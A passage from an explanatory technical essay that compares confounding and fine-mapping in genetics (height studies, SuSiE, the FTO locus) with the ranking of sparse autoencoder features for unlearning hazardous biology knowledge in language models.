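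The two sources agreed closely on the genetics of height, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. But GIANT slightly overestimated how much the variants common in northern Europe add to height. Each error was small, but the analyses of selection summed them over many variants, most only weakly associated with height. Results based on the strongest associations were more consistent between the two sources.

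All 79 GIANT studies had corrected for principal components. Berg and colleagues found little sign of selection among UK Biobank's British participants even without this correction, so they credit the improvement mainly to a more uniform sample. By analogy, choosing closely comparable texts is probably safer than adjusting the scores afterwards. A list of 50 features is also probably more exposed to confounding than the top two or three.

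### How sets of texts differ

A text's source can confound these comparisons much as ancestry does in genetics. Texts from one source tend to share a subject, vocabulary, layout and typical length, and any feature that responds to one of these can get a high score.

Length matters when researchers score a passage by its highest activation, because a longer passage gives a feature more chances to fire. Suppose a feature unrelated to the target has a 1% chance of firing on each token independently. It will fire at least once in 47% of 64-token passages and 87% of 200-token passages. If the target texts have 200 tokens and the comparison texts have 64, the feature will appear to favour the target by about 39 percentage points. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting every text to 64 tokens.

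The overall size of the activations is a less obvious confound. An SAE's encoder multiplies the activation vector by fixed weights, so a longer vector pointing in the same direction tends to increase every active feature. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 short prompts containing contradictions, paradoxes, unresolved puzzles and coherent statements, and looked for features that favoured each kind. Several of the candidates correlated strongly with the length of the activation vector, with |r| as high as 0.91. Such a feature may be tracking the scale of the activations rather than contradiction. A simple check is to divide each feature's activation by the vector's length and see whether the ranking of features changes.

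Lee also checked whether superficial properties could separate coherent statements from the rest. A classifier given only the number of tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and classifiers given only word or character frequencies reached at most 0.52. A classifier given the model's activations reached 0.79, so length and vocabulary alone don't explain its accuracy. If a word-frequency classifier could separate a forget set from a retain set almost perfectly, a high feature score would be much less informative.

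Hamer and Sirota describe a similar check in genetics. Researchers test 15 to 20 random markers unlinked to the candidate gene and dismiss the original association if those markers also correlate with the trait. The equivalent for model features would be to check whether features unrelated to the target, such as those for headings or citations, also separate the sets. Hamer and Sirota stress that researchers must choose the control markers in advance, and the same would apply to control features.

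Correcting for principal components would be difficult with texts. In genetics, a single variant contributes almost nothing to axes computed from 100,000 others. But if half of a collection is about bioweapons, that subject is probably one of the main axes of the model's activations, and subtracting that axis would remove the target along with the confounds. In one layer that Lee examined, the main axis instead tracked the length of the activation vector almost perfectly and accounted for 92% of the variation.

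### Features for reasoning, or for its wording

The most thorough test of this kind of confounding concerns reasoning. Several research groups had compared step-by-step reasoning with other text and interpreted the features that differed most as part of how a model reasons. But step-by-step reasoning also has a characteristic vocabulary, such as "wait" and "let's break down", so Ma and colleagues tested whether the features were responding to the reasoning or to the vocabulary.

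They compared two sets of reasoning texts (worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems and answers to general questions) with ordinary web text. They tested the features with the highest Cohen's d in 22 configurations, covering six models and several layers. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so these features separated the texts fairly well.

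In the first test, Ma and colleagues inserted tokens into text that contained no reasoning. For each feature, they listed the tokens on which it fired most strongly and added three of them to 64-token passages of web text, at the start, spread throughout, or in place of existing words. They also tried inserting two- and three-word sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then calculated d between 500 altered passages and 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the method that produced the largest effect.

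Between 45% and 90% of the features in the main configurations responded. That range includes weak responses, with d as low as 0.2. Strong responses, with d of at least 0.8, made up 23% to 66%. The results varied a good deal between models, as four of the configurations show:

| Model and reasoning texts | Strong response | Medium | Weak | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, mathematics | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
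| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general questions | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

Taking the best of eight insertion methods biases the test slightly towards a positive result. With 500 passages in each group, a feature unaffected by the tokens would reach a d of 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. More importantly, a weak response shows only that the tokens have some influence on a feature, which might also respond to other things. In the Gemma 3 12B configuration in the table, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so the tokens did not fully reproduce the usual response.

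The second test examined features that had shown little or no response, up to 20 per configuration. Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each feature detects from the tokens and passages that activated it most. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. Text without reasoning counted if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase of a reasoning passage counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

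None of the 248 features passed, and Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning features among another 117 from three other models. One feature responded to sentences of the form "to do this, first do that, then do the other", and activated on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. A second responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in advice about packing china. A third activated on first-person accounts full of adverbs like "effectively" and "thoroughly", even when the subject was stocking an office break room, but not on a plainly worded solution to a subtraction problem.

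### Why an SAE might prefer a cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why these features might be common. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that recurs in many reasoning texts, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over n other directions. The SAE then looks for the code z that minimises

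‖h − W z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The dictionary matrix W contains exactly the directions that make up h. The second term penalises the total size of the entries in z.

The directions are at right angles to one another, so each entry can be solved separately. The best value is the true one reduced in size by λ/2, or zero if the true value is smaller than λ/2. The cue is a single entry and loses λ/2 once. The varied part is divided among n entries, each with a typical size of b/√n. As n grows, almost all of them fall below λ/2 and become zero. The theorem limits the squared size that survives, on average:

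E‖z_varied‖² ≤ b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue keeps 64% of its squared size regardless of n. The varied part keeps about 15% if it is spread over 25 directions, 1.2% over 100, and less than 0.001% over 400. A second theorem gives a similar pattern for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations. Neither theorem exactly covers the Gemma SAEs, which penalise the number of active features, but that penalty also tends to eliminate small entries.

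The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction. If a language model used one fixed direction for, say, noticing a mistake and going back, then by the same mathematics, that direction would be preserved as well as the cue is. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, whereas a real SAE learns its directions and might learn one for each common type of reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

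Knowledge of bioweapons could plausibly fit the same pattern, with many separate facts and methods but only a few recurring names and phrases. If it does, an SAE will represent the names more reliably than the methods, and comparing texts will rank features for the names first.

### What the reasoning study leaves open

The study gives strong evidence against treating a high score as proof that a feature represents reasoning. It doesn't show that SAEs contain no information about reasoning, partly because its definition of a reasoning feature is strict. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and remain stable when someone rewords the passage without changing its logic. A feature that met these conditions in 95% of cases might still fail, because Gemini had access to its earlier results and could keep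 searching for exceptions. The experiments don't include the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, which would show how many features of any kind can pass.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One original passage describes the writer deciding how to answer a question about recent AI research, while its paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing quickly. The paraphrase keeps similar facts but drops the deliberation, so a feature that represented deliberation should not activate on it. Conversely, a plan for packing china arguably involves some reasoning, so a feature that represented reasoning could correctly activate on it.

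The tests also cover only one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out the possibility that reasoning depends on many features together, each of which also responds to particular words.

A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. They took the three top features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and amplified them one at a time, adding twice the feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features amplified. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below chance, and the amplification may have disrupted the model's output more generally. The experiment removed no features, so it doesn't show that ablating them would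 leave reasoning intact. A feature that responds to wording could still contribute to the model's answers.

### Choosing a retain set for hazardous biology

Ranking features for unlearning with general text as the retain set tends to select features for biology as a whole, because biology is the most obvious difference between the forget and retain sets. Using harmless biology as the retain set removes much of that difference, so the selected features are closer to the hazard.

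Four invented features show how much this matters. Suppose the forget set and the harmless biology both consist of research papers.

| Feature | Forget set | Wikipedia | Harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in research papers | 30% | 0.5% | 29% |
| Molecular biology | 20% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Virology | 9% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Ways to make a pathogen more dangerous | 0.8% | 0.001% | 0.005% |

Each figure is the share of tokens on which a feature fires. With Wikipedia as the retain set and a threshold of 1%, all four features pass, but the citation feature ranks first and the feature closest to the hazard ranks last. With harmless biology as the retain set and a threshold of 0.01%, only the feature closest to the hazard passes.

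Farrell and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as their general comparison text. Feature 9163, from their case study, responds to ideas about evolution that are part of any biology course, which suggests how broad a biology feature can be. Their main check for side effects used questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so it was unlikely to reveal much damage to ordinary biology.

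In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) applied the same selection rule, using the harmless biology texts that accompany the WMDP test as the retain set. Their example threshold, 0.0001, was a hundred times stricter. They write that Farrell and colleagues used the same harmless texts, but Farrell and colleagues report using WikiText.

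The retain set may also have affected the comparison between methods. Khoriaty and colleagues compared their approach with a retraining method, using Wikipedia text as its retain set. They acknowledge that the retrained model may therefore have learned to treat all biology as dangerous, which would give their own method a slight advantage on biology-related subjects.

These two studies can't show how much the choice of retain set affects unlearning, because they also differed in other ways. Farrell and colleagues worked mainly with chat-tuned models and took their multi-feature results from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, while Khoriaty and colleagues used layer 7 of the version without chat tuning. The studies also used different thresholds and interventions. A direct test would change only the retain set and measure accuracy on both hazardous and ordinary biology.

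Harmless biology is also an imperfect comparison. The two sets may still differ in subfield, with more virology in one and more botany in the other. Hazardous knowledge also builds on ordinary knowledge. In the table, the stricter comparison rejects the virology feature, even though the model might need it to answer dangerous questions. If a model answers those questions entirely with features that it also uses for ordinary virology, no feature that passes the filter will remove the ability. Developers choosing a retain set are therefore partly deciding how much legitimate biology they are willing to lose.

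### Better comparisons

The most direct remedy is to write matched pairs, in which each target text has a partner that differs only in the target concept. A feature's score is then its average difference within pairs:

score = (1/n) Σ [a(targetᵢ) − a(partnerᵢ)]

Any property that both partners share, such as length or format, has no systematic effect on this score. Lee's prompts come close to this design. One describes an object as entirely red and not red at the same time, and its partner describes the object as red on one side and not red on the other. Lee also kept each statement, its rewordings and its partner in the same data split, so no classifier could train on one version and be tested on another. For hazardous biology, a pair might describe a dangerous procedure and a harmless one on the same organism, in the same format and at similar length.

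Family studies in genetics follow similar logic but require more participants. In an example by Hamer and Sirota, detecting an effect that accounts for 5% of the variation takes 432 people in sibling pairs, compared with 152 unrelated people. Family studies can also go wrong. One dataset of about 17,500 sibling pairs seemed to confirm natural selection on height, until its creators found that a software bug had reintroduced confounding by population structure. Matched texts can fail too, if the partners differ in a consistent way the writer didn't notice. In Lee's data, every coherent statement was written as a control, so any wording peculiar to the controls could be mistaken for coherence.

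Researchers who suspect a particular cue can swap it between the sets, adding it to texts without the target and removing it from texts with the target. This produces four kinds of text. Suppose a feature has these average activations:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | 6 | 1 |
| Target absent | 5 | 0 |

A standard comparison would mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right and find a difference of 6. The full table shows how much each cause contributes to that difference. Adding the target raises the activation by 1, whether or not the cue is present, and adding the cue raises it by 5. Ma and colleagues' two tests supply the other two cells. Inserting tokens gives the cue without the target, and paraphrasing gives the target without the cue. The weakness of this method is that researchers must first think of the cue, although asking a language model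 for candidates makes that easier. Inserting words can also make the text unnatural, and a feature may respond to such text for reasons unrelated to the cue.

Another option is to repeat the ranking with a second, independent contrast and keep only the features that score well both times. When Ma and colleagues compared the rankings from their two sets of reasoning texts in the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 lists shared between 11 and 32 features. Two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 features would share fewer than one on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. Still, most features on each list were specific to one kind of reasoning text, which makes them poor candidates for features of reasoning in general.

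Agreement between contrasts is useful only if their confounds differ. Ma and colleagues examined features that appeared in both contrasts and passed the token test, and again found only confounds, including detectors for mathematical notation and formal phrasing. Both contrasts used the same ordinary web text for comparison, so both could score any feature for formal explanatory writing highly. The chopsticks result replicated at a second university because the same confound was present there. The height studies had a better second sample because, as Sohail and colleagues note, the relationship between height and north–south ancestry within Britain is the reverse of the one on the continent. For bioweapons, one contrast could compare research papers on the topic with other research papers, and another could do the same with exam questions.

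The remaining remedy is to score only the relevant part of each example. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applied this to a model that generates images. An earlier method, SAeUron, averages each feature over the whole image, so scenery can affect the ranking. ESSI uses a separate program to outline the object and averages only inside the outline. It then scores each feature i by its share of the total activation:

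score = μᵢ(target) / Σⱼ μⱼ(target) − μᵢ(others) / Σⱼ μⱼ(others)

Here μᵢ is the feature's average activation inside the outlines of either the target object or other objects. To decide how many of the top features to keep, Baker trains classifiers to distinguish the inside of the outline from the outside. Both regions come from the same images, so they share a prompt, style and background.

In tests on 20 kinds of object, with each method's strength tuned by search, ESSI removed the target from 83% of images and SAeUron from 94%. ESSI did slightly less damage to other content. Other objects remained recognisable 99.5% of the time with ESSI and 98.3% with SAeUron, and artistic styles 98.5% of the time with ESSI and 96.9% with SAeUron. This fits the idea that ignoring the background selects more specific features. But the methods also differ in how many features they choose and how they apply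 the change, and ESSI's weaker removal could explain some of why it did less damage.

The textual equivalent would be to compare a feature's scores on sentences that contain hazardous information with its scores on other sentences in the same document, which would share an author, a format and much of their vocabulary. The boundaries are less clear than in an image, because a language model carries information forward from one token to the next. Its response to a dangerous instruction may appear several words later, outside the marked region. This method also can't separate features that fire together inside the region, such as one for a pathogen's name and one for the procedure described in the same sentence.

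## Telling the feature that acts from others that fire with it

Even with well-matched texts, a ranking can put the wrong feature first, because features fire together. Suppose one feature contributes to a model's answers about pathogens, and another fires on nearly the same tokens without affecting the answers. Both will correlate with the answers, and which one ranks higher may be a matter of chance. Geneticists have the same problem with neighbouring variants, and have calculated how often it misleads them and developed methods to deal with it.

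### Why the lead variant is often not the causal one

Take two variants, A and B. A changes the trait and B does not, but people who carry one usually carry the other, so the two correlate at r. An association study gives each variant a z-score, its estimated effect divided by the standard error. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, describe a model behind several fine-mapping methods, in which the z-scores in a region follow a joint normal distribution:

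ẑ ~ N(Rz, R)

Here ẑ is the list of observed scores, z is the list of each variant's own effect on the same scale, and R is the table of correlations between variants. If A's own effect is 5 and B's is 0, their expected scores are 5 and 5r. The random errors in the two scores also correlate at r, because both come from the same people. The difference between the scores therefore has a mean of 5(1 − r) and a variance of 2(1 − r), and the probability that B outranks A is

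P = Φ(−5 √((1 − r) / 2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A study with four times as many people would double A's expected score to 10.

| Correlation r | B's expected score when A's is 5 | Chance that B outranks A | Same chance when A's score is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 4.995 | 46% | 41% |

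More data helps a great deal in separating two variants correlated at r = 0.9, but very little at r = 0.999. If the two always occur together, no amount of data can separate them.

A real region contains many neighbours, and any of them might outrank the causal variant. van de Bunt, Cortes and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci*, simulated this with real human DNA sequences. They chose one causal variant in a region of a million letters, generated 10,000 patients and 10,000 controls, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. When half of all chromosomes carried the variant and each copy multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5, the lead variant was the causal one in 79% of simulations. When 5% of chromosomes carried it and each copy multiplied the odds by 1.1, which is closer to a typical finding, the figure was 2.4%.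 These results assume complete sequence data. With the partial data that most studies have, the range was 70% to 2.4%. (A later review, Adam, Samtal and colleagues (2021), in *Performing post-genome-wide association study analysis*, gives the first result as 21%, which is the share of simulations where the lead variant was not the causal one.)

Larger samples don't help when a region has several causal variants. In the model above, a variant's expected score is the sum of all variants' own effects, each multiplied by that variant's correlation with the one being scored. Suppose two uncorrelated causal variants each have an effect of 5, and a third variant with no effect correlates with both at 0.6. Its expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, compared with 5 for each causal variant, so it should rank first, and more data makes that more certain. Causal variants can also make each other harder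 to detect. Wang and Huang simulated two causal variants with a correlation of 0.73 and large effects in opposite directions. The effects mostly cancelled, and neither variant reached significance after correction for multiple tests.

### Fine-mapping step by step

The oldest approach is conditional regression. Researchers add the lead variant to the regression as a covariate and test the other variants again. If one still shows a significant association, they add it too, and repeat until none does.

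Suppose A and B have z-scores of 5.0 and 4.8 and correlate at 0.95. After adjusting for A, B's score is approximately

(4.8 − 0.95 × 5.0) / √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.16

so B adds almost nothing. But after adjusting for B, A's score is only 1.4, which is not significant either. Conditional regression suggests that the region has one signal but gives little indication of which variant produces it. It can also start badly. If the lead variant is a bystander that correlates with two causal variants, the procedure adjusts for the bystander first.

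Bayesian methods instead give each variant a probability of being causal, called its posterior inclusion probability (PIP). The simplest version assumes that the region has exactly one causal variant. For each variant, researchers calculate a Bayes factor (BF), which measures how much better the data fit if that variant is causal than if none is. If all variants are equally likely to be causal beforehand, then

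PIPⱼ = BFⱼ / Σ BFₖ

If researchers also allow for a very wide range of effect sizes, and the estimates are equally precise, the Bayes factor is proportional to exp(z²/2). For A and B this gives

PIP of A = exp(12.5) / (exp(12.5) + exp(11.52)) ≈ 0.73

and B gets the remaining 0.27. The lead variant is therefore the better guess, but a researcher who picked it every time in such cases would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

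The next step is to build a credible set, the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, usually 95%. Here it has to include both A and B. In the simulations by van de Bunt and colleagues, 95% credible sets contained the causal variant about 98% of the time, slightly more often than they should. Their size depended on the strength of the association. The median set had one variant in the most favourable setting and 15 in an intermediate one, where each copy multiplied the odds by 1.2 and 10% of chromosomes carried the variant. In the least favourable setting, 95% of the sets had more than 500 variants. Results were similar in real data. For 26 regions linked to ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, the median set had 20 variants, and seven sets had fewer than ten.

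A simpler rule, keeping every variant strongly correlated with the lead variant, often gave shorter lists but was less reliable. In the intermediate setting, with a cutoff of r² > 0.9, 24% of the lists with fewer than ten variants did not contain the causal variant.

The "Sum of Single Effects" model, or SuSiE, extends this approach to several causal variants. It writes the list of effects b as a sum:

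b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

Each b_l has exactly one non-zero entry, so it represents one causal variant in an unknown position. Researchers choose L, the largest number of causal variants they want to allow. The algorithm takes the effects in turn. For each one, it subtracts what the other effects currently predict, then calculates the probabilities for the remaining signal as in the one-variant case. It cycles through all L effects until the results stop changing. If α_lj is the probability that effect l belongs to variant j, the variant's overall probability is

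PIPⱼ = 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ) … (1 − α_Lj)

Conditional regression picks one variant at each step and keeps it. SuSiE spreads each effect over all the plausible variants and can revise that spread in later rounds. Zou and colleagues adapted SuSiE to work from z-scores and a table of correlations, without individual DNA data. The z-scores and correlations have to match, though. The researchers found that swapping the two versions of a single variant in one dataset can make the results inaccurate.

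### When the causal variant is missing

Spain and Barrett (2015), in *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits*, call it a crucial assumption that the causal variant is among those considered. The probabilities in the one-variant model always add to one, so if the causal variant is missing, the remaining variants share its probability.

The result can look convincing. Suppose the missing variant would have had a z-score of 5, and the study includes two neighbours that correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.7. Their expected scores are 4.5 and 3.5, so the formula gives the first neighbour a 98% probability of being causal, although neither is. If two uncorrelated neighbours each correlate with the missing variant at 0.7, a model that allows several causal variants may report both as causal, because each predicts part of the trait that the other does not.

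Geneticists can usually fill such gaps by using reference collections of fully sequenced genomes to infer most of the common variants that a study did not read directly. When van de Bunt and colleagues kept only the variants on a commercial chip and inferred the rest, the 95% credible sets still contained the causal variant about 98% of the time.

### The *FTO* region and obesity

Finding the causal variant does not necessarily identify the gene it acts through. The best-known example is *FTO* ("fat mass and obesity associated"). Its variants associated with obesity lie in introns, parts of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein. *RNAs and RNA-Binding Proteins in Immuno-Metabolic Homeostasis and Diseases* reports that people with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kg more than people with none. The association replicated many times, and researchers began by studying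 *FTO* itself.

Early experiments seemed to support that choice. As *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression and BMI* recounts, changing the gene's activity in the brains of mice affected how much they ate, and mice with reduced *Fto* activity had less fat tissue. But these experiments showed only that the gene affects body weight, not that the human variants affect weight by changing the gene's activity.

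*The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* (Chua, Yasar and Harmston, 2022) reviews the evidence for two genes farther away, *IRX3* and *IRX5*. Studies found no link between the variants and the activity of *FTO*. In mouse brains, DNA inside *FTO* physically touches *IRX3*. One variant also disrupts a site where a protein normally binds and suppresses *IRX3* and *IRX5* in developing fat cells. Without that suppression, the cells burn less energy as heat and store more fat.

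This account is well supported but not settled. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports that *IRX3* helps fat cells become the heat-producing kind, the opposite of what the account requires. It also found lower *IRX3* activity in fat from 21 obese people than from nine people of normal weight, although obesity could have caused that difference. In a larger comparison, 2.2% of obese people and 1.0% of lean people carried rare variants that alter the *IRX3* protein. This supports a role for the gene but gives little evidence about the direction of its effect.

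*Complete re-sequencing of a 2Mb topological domain encompassing the FTO/IRXB genes* found another obesity-associated region near *IRX5*, and the contacts that *FTO* and *IRX3* make did not closely match the associated regions. Researchers also disagree about which tissue is involved. The 2021 review *Irx3 and Irx5* focuses on the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates appetite, rather than on fat cells. Wallis and Raffan (2020), in *The Genetic Basis of Obesity and Related Metabolic Diseases*, conclude that the early focus on the closest gene was inappropriate, but note that others have challenged the *IRX3* findings.

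Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it fires, much as geneticists named the obesity signal after the gene around it. The name describes when the feature is active, but the feature may affect something else in the model's answers.

### Co-firing features

The calculation for variants A and B also applies to features, provided the score measures correlation with the model's behaviour. Chance matters less, because more text is easy to get. With enough independent prompts to give the acting feature an expected z-score of 50, a bystander that correlates with it at 0.98 would outrank it less than one time in a million. But more text doesn't fix systematic errors, such as those caused by a bystander that correlates with two acting features.

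When features are ranked by how closely they correlate with a text's topic, a feature that has no effect on the model's answers can rank above one that has an effect. Using more text makes this order more certain but does not correct it.

Another problem is that an SAE's training determines how its dictionary divides up the model's concepts, and those divisions may not suit the researcher. Genetics has no close equivalent to this problem.

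### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several SAE features each cover part of one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for words beginning with L, one for lowercase and one for capitals.

To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than a set amount, they counted it as part of a split. The F1 score combines the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of target words it detects. Splitting was more common in SAEs where fewer features fire at a time.

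Splitting a concept across several features lowers each feature's score. Suppose a concept is present on 6% of forget tokens and never on retain tokens. A single feature for it would have a frequency difference of 6 points. If six features each fire on a sixth of those tokens, each has a difference of only 1 point and ranks below an unrelated feature with a difference of 2. Looking for features that fire together would not reveal that the lowercase and capital features belong to the same concept, because they never fire on the same token. Correlation between genetic variants has almost the opposite effect, since non-causal variants score highly because they are correlated with the causal one.

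### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to represent a concept, but it doesn't fire on some examples of that concept because a more specific feature fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE with the same layer, size and sparsity as the one Farrell and colleagues used for unlearning. Feature 6510 fires on words that start with S (F1 score 0.81), but it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

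To find out which feature supplied the first letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best indicates an initial S. Feature 1085 points only slightly in this "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction is 0.12 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But on the word "short", feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 typically does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's spelling answer far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared.

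The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1, at right angles. If each has its own feature, both features fire on the word "short", and their activations total 2. The SAE can instead point the "short" feature along the sum of the two directions and keep the "starts with S" feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but only one feature fires, with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. This lowers the penalty whether it applies to the number of active features or to their total activation.

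Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates how common absorption is, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly dominates.

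Absorption means that suppressing a general feature can leave gaps in unlearning. If an SAE had absorbed "dangerous pathogen" into features for particular organisms, clamping the general feature only where it fires, as Farrell and colleagues did, would not change the model's activations on those organisms' names. The specific features might also fire too rarely to rank highly. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with hazardous biology, and the rate could be quite different from that for first letters, which form an unusually tidy hierarchy.

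### Adding similar features to the list

Liu and colleagues tested whether splitting causes rankings to miss useful features. They first compared the 100 top-ranked features with sets that combined the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. They repeated the draw 32 times for three tasks: making Gemma 2 2B follow a passage that contradicts its training, changing the sentiment of its writing, and making it less toxic. Some of these sets steered the model more successfully than the top 100.

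This is weaker evidence against rankings than it may seem, because about half of the random draws would come from the top 100. A typical mixed set therefore shares roughly 75 of its 100 features with the top 100. If the features from rank 50 to rank 150 were equally useful, about half of the mixed sets would do better than the top 100 by chance. The experiment suggests that order matters little in this range, but it doesn't test the features at the top of the list.

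Liu and colleagues also compared each feature's direction with that of a linear probe for the task. Similarity fell quickly with rank, but several low-ranked features were still very similar to the probe. They interpret these as parts of split concepts. Their method, neighbour-integrated feature selection, works down the ranking and adds each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, taken from a longer list of candidates. It reduces each neighbour's strength according to its similarity to the features already chosen, and stops when the set reaches its intended size.

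The method improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and in 11 of 12 on Gemma 3 12B. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in reducing toxicity in Llama 2 7B with features ranked by difference in means. On Gemma 2 2B, ten of the 12 gains were 1.2 percentage points or less. The small gains call for caution because baseline success rates for the same model and task differ by up to six points between the paper's main results and its comparison with simpler selection rules.

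It is also unclear whether the neighbours are parts of the same concept. In the toxicity task, a feature for strong frustration or anger had plausible neighbours, for profanity and negative emotion, but their similarity was only about 0.2. A feature for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks with a similarity of 0.44. The experiments only tested steering, so they don't show whether including neighbours would remove knowledge more completely. A search by similarity could also miss absorption, where the specific feature may point only slightly in the general feature's direction.

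### Dictionary size

If small dictionaries merge unrelated concepts and large ones split them, the size of the dictionary should affect unlearning. Hatua and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with between 4,000 and 64,000 features on every layer of four models. They measured selectivity, which is approximately

selectivity = increase in loss on forget texts / increase in loss on retain texts

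Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a selectivity of 5 means the intervention harmed predictions on the forget texts five times as much as on the retain texts. The table also shows the overlap between features active on forget texts and those active on retain texts, again among the 2,048 highest-scoring features.

| Model | Selectivity with 4,000 features | Selectivity with 64,000 | Overlap with 4,000 | Overlap with 64,000 |
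|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 89% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 97% | 46% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 90% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 91% | 74% |

Larger dictionaries made unlearning much more selective in the two largest models but slightly less selective in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps when it separates the features for the two kinds of text. The figures for overlap between those features support this only in part. Overlap fell by about half in both GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but selectivity rose by about a third in one and fivefold in the other. In the Llama model, overlap rose from 91% to 95% as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 features, yet selectivity also rose, from 3.08 to 4.35.

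Selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much the model forgot. Hatua and colleagues also suppressed the same numbers of features at every dictionary size. The maximum, 500, is about 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest, so the intervention may have become narrower as the dictionaries grew. This could explain how larger dictionaries can improve selectivity despite producing more absorption. More specific features cause less damage elsewhere, but a fixed number of them may cover less of the target knowledge. The results also come from models that had only just learned about the invented authors they were made to forget, and knowledge of hazardous biology is probably more closely connected to a model's other knowledge.

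### Could fine-mapping work on features?

In principle, researchers could apply SuSiE to features without changing the mathematics. They would record each feature's activation on many prompts and a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers the correct answer. SuSiE would then return probabilities and credible sets. A set of three features would mean that the data support one signal, but researchers could not tell from the data which of the three carries it.

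SuSiE's output would be harder to interpret for model features than it is in genetics. SuSiE assumes that effects add up and that only a few features matter, but a model may combine features in more complicated ways or spread a capability over hundreds of them. It also assumes that nothing outside the regression produces the correlation, but the text affects both the features and the answer. A high probability would therefore show only that a feature predicts the behaviour better than the other candidates do.

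The closest published attempt appears to be *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, the study that compared features with knockoffs, their synthetic copies. It examined an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. It fitted one regression to the 512 most active features and their copies together. Each feature's score was

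W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its copy|

The procedure selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. It resembles fine-mapping because the joint regression counts only what each feature adds to the other 511.

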